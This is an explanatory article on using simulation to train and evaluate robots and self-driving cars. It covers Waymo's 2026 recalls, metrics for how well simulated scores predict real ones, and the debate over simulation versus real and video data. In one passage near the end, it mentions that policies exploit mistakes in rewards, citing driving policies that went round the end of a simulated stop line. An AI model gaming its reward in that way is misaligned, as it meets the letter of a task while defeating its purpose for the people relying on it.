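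Waymo's simulated traffic reacts to the car, so it can be used for reinforcement learning as well as testing. In February 2026 the company introduced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from its sister company Google DeepMind. It generates camera images and matching lidar scans (laser measurements of distance), so engineers can create scenes that no Waymo car has recorded. Learned simulators suit driving better than handling objects, because an error of a few millimetres in a generated street rarely matters. The scene still has to behave correctly, and a company can practise only the rare events created by a person or found by a search program.

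### Floods, cones and hand signals

Waymo's 2026 recalls concern rare events of this kind. A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect. Waymo owns the cars and addresses defects by changing their software or restricting where they drive.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. That day, Waymo further restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, to reduce their chance of meeting flooded high-speed roads. In May, it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

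The second filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and 13 events that took place over little more than five weeks. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned motorway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software failed to recognize the zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. It updated the software on all its driverless cars by 29 June.

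Waymo left the cause of the defect blank on both forms, and neither form mentions simulation. The filings therefore don't show whether the company's simulators lacked such scenes, showed them wrongly, or included them but counted the car's behaviour as acceptable. In the flood case, unrealistic simulated water is an unlikely explanation, because the car detected the water and carried on anyway. That decision may have come from the situations the software had practised or the way they were scored, but it could equally have come from a rule that an engineer wrote by hand.

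A very large number of simulated miles did not stop the failures behind these recalls from reaching public roads. The recalls are not evidence that simulation is of little use, though, because nobody outside the company knows how many failures it caught before release. Every car of a generation runs much the same software, so when a failure does get through, seven cars can make the same mistake on the same day.

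Waymo's cars entered closed motorway lanes again after the June update. On 20 November the company announced two more recalls, over this problem and over cars that had failed to stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A few days earlier, California had barred Waymo from the state's motorways (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026).

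Waymo had known that hand signals were difficult. In August, Thirumalai had used a police officer signalling at the site of a collision as an example of a scene that requires reasoning about intent. Cars cannot practise reading hand signals in simulators like GigaFlow, because these represent road users as boxes with a size, a position and a speed. A car could learn to avoid hitting the officer in such a simulator, but not to follow the officer's signals.

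## How well simulated scores predict real ones

Engineers can test a policy thousands of times in simulation for every test on a robot, so they need to know how well simulated scores predict real ones. The kind of accuracy they need depends on their purpose. To improve a simulator, they check whether simulated robots and objects move like real ones. To choose between policies, they need the simulator to rank them correctly. To decide whether a policy is ready for use, they need its simulated success rate to match its real one.

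### Movement, order and success rate

Engineers check movement by replaying recorded commands in the simulator, as they do in system identification. Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error as

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\big\|^2,$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step *t* and *T* the number of steps. This takes no extra robot time if recordings already exist, but the simulator runs in an open loop, so small errors add up. Suppose engineers replay a push of 10 newtons on a one-kilogram block, with friction 0.5 in the simulator and 0.4 on the real table. The simulated block is half a centimetre behind the real one after a tenth of a second, and 49 centimetres behind after a full second. A policy that can sense the block would correct much of this. Replays are also sensitive to where objects start. *R2S-Eval* (2026)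 notes that a small error in an object's starting position can change when the hand makes contact, so a successful real attempt can fail in the replay.

To check the order of policies, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. Let policy *i* score $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ on the robot, and let $\Delta x_i$ and $\Delta y_i$ be how far these scores lie above (or, if negative, below) their averages over all *N* policies. The coefficient is

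$$r = \frac{\sum_i \Delta x_i\,\Delta y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \Delta x_i^2\;\sum_i \Delta y_i^2}}.$$

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. It equals 1 when the points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie exactly on a rising straight line, and is near 0 when higher simulated scores do not go with higher real ones. The line can be any rising line, so the two scores need not be equal. In this invented example, every simulated score is too high:

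| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 10% |
| B | 62% | 20% |
| C | 64% | 30% |
| D | 76% | 45% |
| E | 83% | 60% |

The simulated and real scores have a correlation of 0.99 and rank the policies in the same order, but the performance gap, the difference between a policy's two scores, averages 35 points. A team could use this simulator to choose policy E over policy D, but not to estimate how often E would fail. E fails about one time in six in simulation and four times in ten in reality.

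### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues tested nine policies that drove a small wheeled robot to a given point. They scanned a laboratory room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles. They then ran each policy three times on the same 15 routes, both in the room and in its digital copy. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

With simulator settings close to those of a 2019 research competition, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, whereas the real robot stopped. Policies had learned to cut corners by sliding.

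Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of noise in the robot's movements. The best one, with no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation to 0.844. But they chose the settings that suited these nine policies and did not check them on new ones, so 0.844 is probably too optimistic. With these settings, the simulator still put 5 of the 36 possible pairs of policies in the wrong order on a score that also rewards short routes, down from 9.

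### SIMPLER and PolaRiS

Simulators can also test policies that learned from real demonstrations. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of scenes for such tests. They placed simulated objects over a photograph of the real background, copied real textures onto the objects, and adjusted the simulated arm to match recorded movements. They wanted the simulator to rank policies in the same order as real tests, without having to match the real success rates.

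They also proposed a second measure, because correlation can change a great deal with chance differences between policies that perform about equally well. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) counts how much real performance is at stake when the simulator gets an order wrong:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|y_i-y_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(x_i<x_j)\neq(y_i<y_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. In the invented table, the MMRV is zero. If B had scored 65 per cent in simulation, it would have ranked above C, even though C scores 10 points higher in the real world. B and C would each contribute 0.1, and the MMRV would be 0.2 / 5 = 0.04.

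Li, Hsu and colleagues compared six policies on three tasks with a robot built by Google: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening and closing drawers. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.92, and the MMRV averaged 0.056. On the can task, ranking mistakes grew with replay error. The fitted arm had a replay error of 0.131 and an MMRV of 0.031, while two worse-fitted versions had replay errors of 0.267 and 0.432 and MMRVs of 0.070 and 0.100. Varying the can's weight between 10 and 80 grams and the gripper's friction coefficient between 0.25 and 2 mattered much less, and the correlation stayed between 0.96 and 0.99.

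On a second robot arm, the WidowX, the researchers tested only three policies, with 24 real trials per policy on most tasks. For stacking one block on another, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 1.000. Two of the policies never succeeded in simulation or in reality, and the third succeeded in 3 of 24 real trials and 4 per cent of simulated ones. The correlation was perfect because these results give only two distinct points, which always fit a straight line.

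*AutoEval* (2025) later found that SIMPLER's scores were badly wrong for one policy, Open-π0, which did very poorly in simulation at putting an eggplant in a sink but often succeeded on the robot. Such cases limit how well a team can correct scores that are consistently too high. A line fitted through the five policies in the invented table predicts that a new policy scoring 70 per cent in simulation would score about 36 per cent on the robot, but this works only if the simulator's errors affect the new policy as they affected the other five.

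SIMPLER's photographed backgrounds also require a fixed camera, while many newer policies use a camera on the robot's wrist. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore rebuilds whole scenes in three dimensions from videos a few minutes long. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents surfaces as many small coloured discs that software can draw from any angle. An ordinary physics engine moves the objects. Building a new scene takes a person less than 20 minutes.

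Researchers compared five policies, including two versions of π0, on six tasks, each in its own scene, with 20 real and 50 simulated attempts per policy. Scores included partial credit for steps such as lifting the object. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 across the scenes and was 0.81 in the worst one.

These figures depend on first training each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, mixed with real data. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies, and too much training on the simulated demonstrations lowered it again. To find out why the step was needed, Jain and colleagues ran one policy on half-real, half-simulated set-ups. Performance did not drop with real images and simulated movements, but it fell by about 25 per cent over three tasks with simulated images and real movements. Most of the error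 on these tasks therefore came from the simulated images.

Jain and colleagues also tried two alternatives. On LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95 per cent, although some did well and others badly on the real robot. The scores were too close together to rank the policies, a problem Kadian and colleagues had also found with navigation. The developers of Ctrl-World, a learned simulator, had reported accurate rankings, but Jain and colleagues found that it often hallucinated during contact with objects and had an MMRV of 0.22.

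### Newer tests

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five newer policies on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and on a real arm. The tests changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects, and each real score came from at most 45 trials. SIMPLER, which had no test with new objects, averaged a correlation of 0.40, far below the original 0.92. The policies, tasks and robot were all different, so it is unclear what caused the drop. The other two simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, averaged 0.73 and 0.79. Correlation also varied with the type of change, and VLA-Arena's was 0.99 for reworded instructions but 0.24 for changes in appearance.

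Other tests in 2026 gave higher figures. *SO-101 Bench* ranked five policies in the right order, though all five scored higher in simulation than on the robot. *WorldComposer* reports a correlation of 0.91, with simulated and real success rates nearly equal. *H2RBench* compared four methods of learning from human and robot demonstrations and found a correlation of 0.97 with robot data only and 0.89 with the most human data. *MolmoSpaces* reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, measured against 752 real trials from an outside benchmark. Its results for opening and closing things are less certain because there were fewer real trials.

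| Simulator | Policies | Tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian's room, before and after tuning | 9 | 1 | 0.18, 0.84 |
| SIMPLER, Google robot | 6 | 3 | 0.92 on average |
| SIMPLER, WidowX arm | 3 | 4 | 0.58 to 1.00 |
| PolaRiS | 5 | 6 | 0.90 on average |
| SIMPLER, 2026 test | 5 | 9 | 0.40 on average |
| VLA-Arena | 5 | 9 | 0.73 on average |
| REALM | 5 | 9 | 0.79 on average |
| *SO-101 Bench* | 5 | 5 kinds | 0.90 |
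| *WorldComposer* | 4 | 3 | 0.91 |
| *H2RBench* | 4 | 4 | 0.97, 0.89 |

### What five policies can show

Most of these correlations rest on very few policies. A standard approximation gives the 95 per cent interval for a correlation as

$$\tanh\!\Big(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N-3}}\Big).$$

For $r = 0.90$ and five policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. For three policies, the formula divides by zero and gives no interval. The SO-101 team reports a narrower interval, 0.66 to 0.97, but it seems to come from resampling the trials of the same five policies. If so, it reflects chance variation in the trials but not how the correlation might change with five other policies. The team calls its intervals wide and treats the result as evidence about ranking, not as a precise calibration.

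Some studies get more data points by combining several tasks in one correlation, as *H2RBench* does with its 16 pairs of method and task. This can hide errors in how the simulator ranks policies. Suppose policy P succeeds in 90 per cent of real attempts at an easy task and policy Q in 80 per cent, while at a hard task they succeed in 20 and 10 per cent. If the simulator gives P and Q 80 and 90 per cent on the easy task, and 10 and 20 on the hard one, it ranks them wrongly on both tasks. Yet the correlation over the four pairs of scores is 0.96, because the simulated and real scores are both much higher on the easy task than on the hard one.

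### Seventeen successes in 25 trials

Real scores are uncertain too, and readers often can't tell how uncertain. Abuelsamen found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands report the number of trials behind a success rate. Ninety-eight of the papers define success, but no two use the same criterion. One paper on grasping requires the hand to hold the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second in simulation. For turning an object in the hand, some papers accept an orientation error of 23 degrees and others only 6.

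*DexFormer 2.0* (2026) presents one policy, trained in simulation, that controls many combinations of robot arm and hand. The team trained a second policy to copy it from depth images and joint readings, then ran the second policy on a real arm. With the Revo3 hand, which the original policy had never used on that arm, the robot moved an object into a basket in 17 of 25 trials (68 per cent). With the LEAP hand, which the original policy had used on that arm, the robot succeeded in 23 of 25 (92 per cent).

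For a measured rate $\hat{p}$ in *n* trials, the Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the result:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95 per cent confidence, $z$ is 1.96. With $\hat{p} = 0.68$ and $n = 25$, the top of the fraction is 0.757 ± 0.198 and the bottom is 1.154, so the interval runs from 48 to 83 per cent. The LEAP hand's interval runs from 75 to 98 per cent. If the two hands were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 7 times in 100.

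Narrowing the interval to about five points either side of 68 per cent would take roughly 330 trials, and the result would still apply only to the objects tested. The Revo3 hand succeeded in all five trials with one object and two of five with another, so its average would probably change with a different set of objects.

### Reading a reported gap

The difference between a simulated score and a real one can mislead if the two measure different things. In simulation, the DexFormer policy averaged 51 per cent on the six combinations of arm and hand that it had not trained on. On the real robot, which used one of those combinations, Revo3, the score was 68 per cent. This does not show that the policy works better in reality, because the simulated trials used other objects and a different test of success, and the robot ran the copy of the policy. The DexFormer team warns against comparing the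 two figures directly.

Even when the simulated and real tests use the same task and success criterion, the measured gap is uncertain because both scores are. SimRetract's robot grasped 94 per cent of retractors in simulation and 90 per cent in reality, with 50 trials in each. By a standard calculation, those results are consistent with a real success rate anywhere from 8 points above the simulated rate to 16 points below it.

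Whether a policy scores higher in simulation or on a real robot often depends on where it was trained. The SO-101 policies learned the task from simulated demonstrations alone and did better in simulation. SIMPLER tested six policies trained on real data at picking up a can, and five scored lower in simulation. A low simulated score for a policy trained on real data may mean only that the simulator's images are unfamiliar to it.

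Simulated trials can make a real estimate more precise if engineers pair some of them with real ones. They start a simulated and a real attempt from the same situation, measure how the outcomes differ, and use the difference to correct the average of many further simulated attempts. A method called SureSim combines simulated and paired real trials to give confidence intervals on real performance. With unlimited simulation, the best correction of this simple kind makes *n* paired trials worth about

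$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

ordinary real trials, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the simulated and real outcomes of single attempts. At $\rho = 0.8$, 25 paired trials are worth about 69, and at 0.3 only about 27. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of testing for robots and other physical systems, SureSim gained no precision over real trials alone when that correlation was low. A high correlation between policies' average scores is no guarantee here, since a simulator can give the right failure rate while failing on the wrong attempts.

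A reported gap between simulated and real scores can be treated as an estimate for one policy on the objects and conditions tested, if both scores use the same criterion and come with trial counts. A small gap for a policy that stacks blocks is weak evidence that the same simulator would accurately score a policy that pours water. To trust the simulator for choosing between new policies, a reader needs a correlation between simulated and real scores, measured on several similar policies and the same kind of task.

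## Can simulation supply what general-purpose robots need?

A general-purpose robot would cook in one kitchen, fold laundry in another and stock shelves in a shop, without engineers preparing it for each job. The policies described so far learned one skill or a group of similar ones. Because simulators can produce practice cheaply and in almost any amount, some roboticists expect them to supply most of the experience such a robot needs. Their argument has four premises:

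1. General skill takes far more experience than real robots now provide.
2. Engineers can simulate the tasks that matter at an acceptable cost.
3. What a policy learns in simulation transfers to hardware with little real data.
4. No other source of experience is cheaper.

Most of the people in this debate accept the first premise and reject at least one of the others.

### A hundred thousand years of recordings

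In a widely quoted estimate of the shortage, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material that trains a large vision-language model (*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, 2025). Robots need recordings that pair video with motor commands, and the largest such dataset at the time held about one year of them. People had collected it in under a year by operating robots remotely. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as a language model's would take 100,000 years.

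The number depends on the language model. The biggest ones train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), as Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot*. Fifteen trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words, which would take about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. GPT-3, a 2020 model, trained on about 300 billion tokens, which would take about 1,700 years at the same pace.

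Collection has also sped up. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours (about 11 years) of real robotics data in less than a year. That is still under one per cent of the GPT-3 figure.

Simulators can easily produce such quantities. GigaFlow, the self-play driving simulator, would take about three and a half months to simulate 100,000 years of driving on one machine with eight graphics processors.

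But years of data are a poor measure of what a robot can learn from them. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data from sorting more than 100 million packages, at about seven seconds each. Another 22 years of sorting would teach a robot little about laundry. Goldberg makes the same point about factory robots, which work around the clock but mostly repeat a few movements.

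A robot may also need less robot experience if it starts with knowledge from elsewhere. General AI models have learned from text and pictures that plates go on tables and that wet floors are slippery. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested how useful this knowledge is for controlling robots. Working with the AI company Anthropic, they connected general models with no robotics training to several robots, including a simulated arm in a kitchen. The arm's tasks included putting a plate on the stove, and the simulator paused while the model generated its next command.

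When the models directly controlled the gripper, they each completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the tasks. They did far better when they supervised a pretrained robot policy, accepting or overruling its movements, but this combination still did worse than the policy alone. Older models lost most of the policy's performance by overruling it badly or accepting its mistakes. The best recent models kept most of it and also helped on tasks the policy could not do alone. The models' general knowledge therefore helped to decide what to do, but most of the skill in moving came from the robot policy.

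Other researchers have the models write control programs. *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks* presents one such system, CaP-Agent0. The Decoder, a news site, reports that in tests on seven manipulation tasks, general models failed without building blocks designed by people, but that automated debugging and a growing store of reusable functions made up for much of this shortfall.

Newer models may do better without such help. The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder claims in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks with no further training. He calls this a "step function in capabilities" over earlier models and cites a test by Robocurve, a start-up that evaluates general models on real robots.

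By Vedder's own account, though, Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind to train on first-person video and recordings of remote-controlled robots. If so, Astra's success doesn't show that robots can do without robot data. Robocurve's founders warn, in their profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, that models that look strong in simulation can do much worse on real robots. That warning applies to the simulated-arm results in *Claude plays robotics*.

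### Ropes, wine glasses and T-shirts

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that simulated walking succeeded because the floor is passive, but that most valuable robot work is more like hammering. He says simulators cannot yet reproduce things such as a rope, a balloon or a half-full glass of wine well enough. People and animals are harder still. In his view, companies can train robots in simulation to run, jump and dance, but not to fold a T-shirt or paint a wall.

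Goldberg agrees about manipulation, where he calls simulation "notoriously unreliable". Friction depends on microscopic variations in a surface, and gripping slightly deforms both the object and the gripper. Both effects are hard to measure. He writes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Their argument assumes that inaccurate physics leads to failure on hardware, but the assembly robots are a counterexample. They fitted real parts with gaps of a few hundredths of a millimetre after training in simulators with much larger contact errors, because their search strategy worked over a range of forces. Assembly is also paid manual work. But a socket stays in place and guides the peg, whereas a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it, and a robot cannot try again after dropping a glass.

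In a 2026 article for the newsletter Understanding AI, Kai Williams describes a project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that relied on variety instead of accuracy. The researchers generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot movements in 94,200 different scenes. The real robot then completed several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the project, told Williams that enough diversity could overcome the sim-to-real gap.

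The team chose rigid and hinged objects because current simulators handle them well, and did not attempt cloth, rope, food, liquids or inserting parts. The project is therefore good evidence that variety helps where the simulated physics is already adequate. It doesn't test Lee's claim, which is about what the team left out.

Even where the physics is good enough, somebody has to build the scenes and define success. In the 2017 hammering study that Lee used as an example, a simulated hand learned nothing when rewarded only for driving in the nail. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours of training. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours and held the hammer better. Williams notes that hand-written rewards like these take a lot of work and rarely carry over to another task, which is a serious drawback for a robot meant to do thousands of tasks.

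Scenes also take time to build by hand. A person needs up to 20 minutes to rebuild one with PolaRiS, the system for testing policies in simulated copies of real rooms. At that pace, 94,200 scenes would take nearly 16 years of full-time work, so Ai2's approach is practical only because a program makes the scenes.

AI agents that write code can take over some of this work. In DemoFoundry, the project that translated simulated images into realistic video, agents rebuilt 1,884 real clips in a simulator. Berman and colleagues gave general-purpose AI models a graphics processor and four hours to train policies for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The models chose the reward, the training environment and the network. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies, but no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

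Agents make simulations faster to build but not more accurate. An agent may write a T-shirt scene in minutes, but the shirt's motion still depends on the physics engine. Comparing the simulated scene with a real recording catches some errors, but a wrong scene can still match the recording, as it did with the sliding block whose mass and friction were both wrong. Agents can also make mistakes in the reward, and policies learn to exploit these just as they exploit human mistakes. The self-driving policies in Tartu exploited such a loophole by driving round the end of a simulated stop line.

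### Supplement or substitute

Sergey Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0 and π0.5, the pretrained robot policies used in many of the experiments above. In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, he warned that data from sources such as simulation, video of people, and recordings people make with hand-held grippers can supplement real robot data but cannot replace it.

He argues that the problem gets worse as models improve. A more capable model is better at telling the substitute from the real thing, so less of what it learns from the substitute affects its behaviour on the robot. Engineers can hide the differences, for example by making real and simulated images look alike, but this withholds information that the model could use. The co-training experiments with a T-shaped block support this last point, since identical images lowered the success rate when the simulated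 and real physics differed.

One reader replied that nobody doubts real-world practice is best, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. The reader pointed out that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills. Levine answered that quite a few readers had called the essay obvious, about half of them meaning obviously right and the other half obviously wrong.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Levine saw a larger role for simulation, but only at a later stage. Trainee pilots learn a great deal in flight simulators because they know they will have to fly a real aircraft. A network trained on simulated and real data has no such goal and just learns to do well at both, like someone who gets very good at a flying game. Levine expects a model with a strong foundation in real data to make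 much better use of simulation, just as language models could learn from artificial text after training on large amounts of human writing.

He also argued that a robot cannot learn new facts about the world from experience it generates itself, though it can rehearse and compare alternatives. The facts in a physics engine come from the people who wrote its equations. Those facts were nearly enough for walking, but the objection is stronger for cloth and food, where the equations are poor or require a lot of computation. Levine expects the best synthetic experience to come from models trained on real recordings.

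In mixed training, simulated demonstrations reduced the number of real ones needed, but their benefit levelled off, which fits "supplement" better than "substitute". Two apparent exceptions are hard to interpret because both projects started from Physical Intelligence's pretrained models, which had already learned from real robots. DemoFoundry's robot did almost as well with translated simulated demonstrations as with 50 real ones per task, and SimRetract's robot took retractors from a surgeon without any real demonstrations. These projects show that a task may need no new real data after such pretraining, as Levine would expect.

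Vedder also puts imitation first, but he expects reinforcement learning in simulation to be indispensable afterwards. He compares robots with language models, which learned to guess confidently and to treat their own earlier mistakes as evidence when they were trained only to imitate text. They became more reliable when developers let them attempt whole problems and rewarded correct results. Robot policies trained by imitation are unreliable too, and people usually fix this by watching the robot, correcting it and adding the corrections to the training data. Vedder considers it untenable to do this for every new task. He expects engineers to rebuild real situations in a simulator instead, let the policy practise there and return it to the robot.

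He specifies "traditional" simulation, meaning a physics engine rather than a simulator learned from video. The evidence for this kind of simulation is mixed. *WEVO*'s humanoid did worse after further practice in a physics engine and much better after practice in a learned simulator. In another project, a robot got better at peg insertion after reinforcement learning in simulation, combined with real demonstrations. Vedder could reply that *WEVO*'s physics simulator didn't copy the real scene closely enough, and its developers did suspect that the simulated images were to blame. But then his plan would depend on accurate reconstruction, which is difficult for the objects on Lee's list.

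The RAI Institute, a robotics research organization, reports that the opposite order has been the most successful so far, with engineers training a base model in simulation and then refining it with data close to the particular robot and task. The two orders may suit different skills. Walking policies can learn from scratch in simulation, but a robot hand that starts with random actions may never drive in a nail.

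### The price of real experience

If simulation has to compete with other sources of training data, cost matters as much as accuracy. GigaFlow simulated 9,500 years of driving for less than a dollar per year of driving, though without camera images or contact physics. Remote operation needs a robot and a person for every hour of recording. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot touches, and that only a fraction of their recordings are useful.

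Robots have become much cheaper. Levine told Patel that he used a $400,000 research robot in 2014 and later bought arms for $30,000 each, while Physical Intelligence now pays about $3,000 per arm. Over 2,000 hours of use, two such arms cost $3 an hour before repairs. Most of the remaining cost is therefore probably the operator's wage, which does not fall when hardware gets cheaper.

Many companies now record people instead, which requires no robot. Williams describes a start-up, Shift, that offered to clean New York apartments for free so that its cleaners could film the work with cameras in their caps. Figure, a humanoid robot company, pays people to film their daily tasks through an app. According to Figure's *Introducing Index* (2026), they have uploaded 16 million videos and earned $15 million, or about 94 cents per video. The company has committed more than $1 billion to data and computing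 over 12 months.

Figure receives 4.9 years of video a day. At that rate, it would take 56 years to collect 100,000 years of video, or under seven months if the company achieves its planned hundredfold increase. Some of the video will fail the company's checks for quality, fraud and duplicates. Still, if Goldberg's gap were only a shortage of hours, human video could close it without simulation.

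Figure counts 116 different environments, 1,146 objects and 373 tasks in every 1,000 hours of video. Ai2's simulator produced about 16,500 scenes per 1,000 hours. The simulated scenes vary far more, if a generated room counts as much as a real one. But Figure's recordings include cloth, food and liquids, which Ai2 avoided.

Human video has no motor commands, and Goldberg considers recovering precise finger movements from two-dimensional images an unsolved problem. Figure argues that human movement transfers more easily to humanoids because their bodies resemble ours. Its example, in *Project Go-Big*, is a robot that learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone. Navigation requires little precise contact, so this is weak evidence that human video can teach robots to use their hands.

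Rodney Brooks, who warned about simulated robots in 1992, makes the strongest case against video. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbled and took four times as long, although she could still see and move her hand. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors like those the anaesthetic numbed, and a camera records none of their signals.

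Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people had long known how to record them in a form that preserves what matters. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, and he calls it "probably dumb" to try teaching dexterity without one. The earlier test of image, video and robot models partly supports him, because their internal signals usually showed whether there was contact but little about how strong it was.

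Brooks aims this argument at companies that train on human video, but it applies differently to simulation. A physics engine calculates a force for every contact, which video doesn't record. However, engineers have to decide which aspects of touch to simulate, and Brooks argues that nobody knows which ones dexterity needs. Even a crude sense of touch can help. Pan's robot hand, working without cameras, inserted far more pegs when it had a simple measure of fingertip contact, though still fewer than a human hand.

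Research on robot hands has shifted to demonstrations, but this is not clear evidence against simulation. Demonstrations accounted for 22 of 34 papers in 2025 and, by Abuelsamen's count, 8 of 13 so far in 2026, so the share has stopped rising. The tasks also changed. Between 2022 and 2025, papers on coordinating two hands rose from 1 to 16 and papers on using tools from 2 to 15, while work on turning an object in one hand declined. Rewards for two-handed tasks and tool use are harder to write than rewards for turning a cube, so researchers may have switched for that reason rather than because simulated contact was inadequate.

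Goldberg himself proposes collecting data from robots doing paid work. Companies would combine learned policies with conventional engineering, which plans movements from geometry and physics, to make robots reliable enough for one job. The data from that job would then help the robots learn related ones, just as Ambi's machines moved from sorting packages to stacking them.

Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, told Williams this was a "chicken-and-egg problem", because robots need a lot of data before anyone will pay for their work. Levine is more optimistic, since a robot that breaks a dish can try again, unlike a car that crashes. In September 2025, he gave a median estimate of five years until robots can run a household by themselves. Brooks expects even the first profitable humanoids with minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

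### Results that would change minds

Lee and Goldberg mainly dispute that engineers can simulate the important tasks. More success with apples and plates would not answer this objection, but a policy trained only in simulation would answer it by folding unfamiliar shirts and carrying full glasses in rooms nobody had scanned, particularly if it had no pretraining on real robots.

Levine disputes how little real data is needed for transfer. He claims that better models gain less from substitutes for real data. Researchers could test this by training policies of increasing size on the same small set of real recordings and a growing amount of simulated data, then measuring their success on real robots. If the larger policies needed less real data to reach the same score, his argument would be much weaker. The policies would have to start without any robot pretraining, because the test would not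 count real data used in pretraining.

Brooks rejects every large source of training data now available for dexterity, so his argument does not favor human video over simulation. He would have to reconsider if a robot learned to light matches or button shirts from video alone. If a robot learned these tasks with simple simulated touch, that would show that dexterity requires less of the human sense of touch than he believes.

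Vedder's forecast depends on simulated practice taking fewer resources than practice on the robot. But one arm needed only about ten minutes of physical practice to refine a grasp it had learned in simulation, though a person had to reset the task after each attempt. If robots learn to reset their own tasks, rebuilding each scene in a simulator may no longer be worth the effort.

Settling the dispute over cost would take a different test. Teams would spend the same budget on simulation, remote operation or human video, then run the resulting policies on the same unfamiliar tasks. The budget would have to cover the engineers who build the simulator and the real data used to train any pretrained model.
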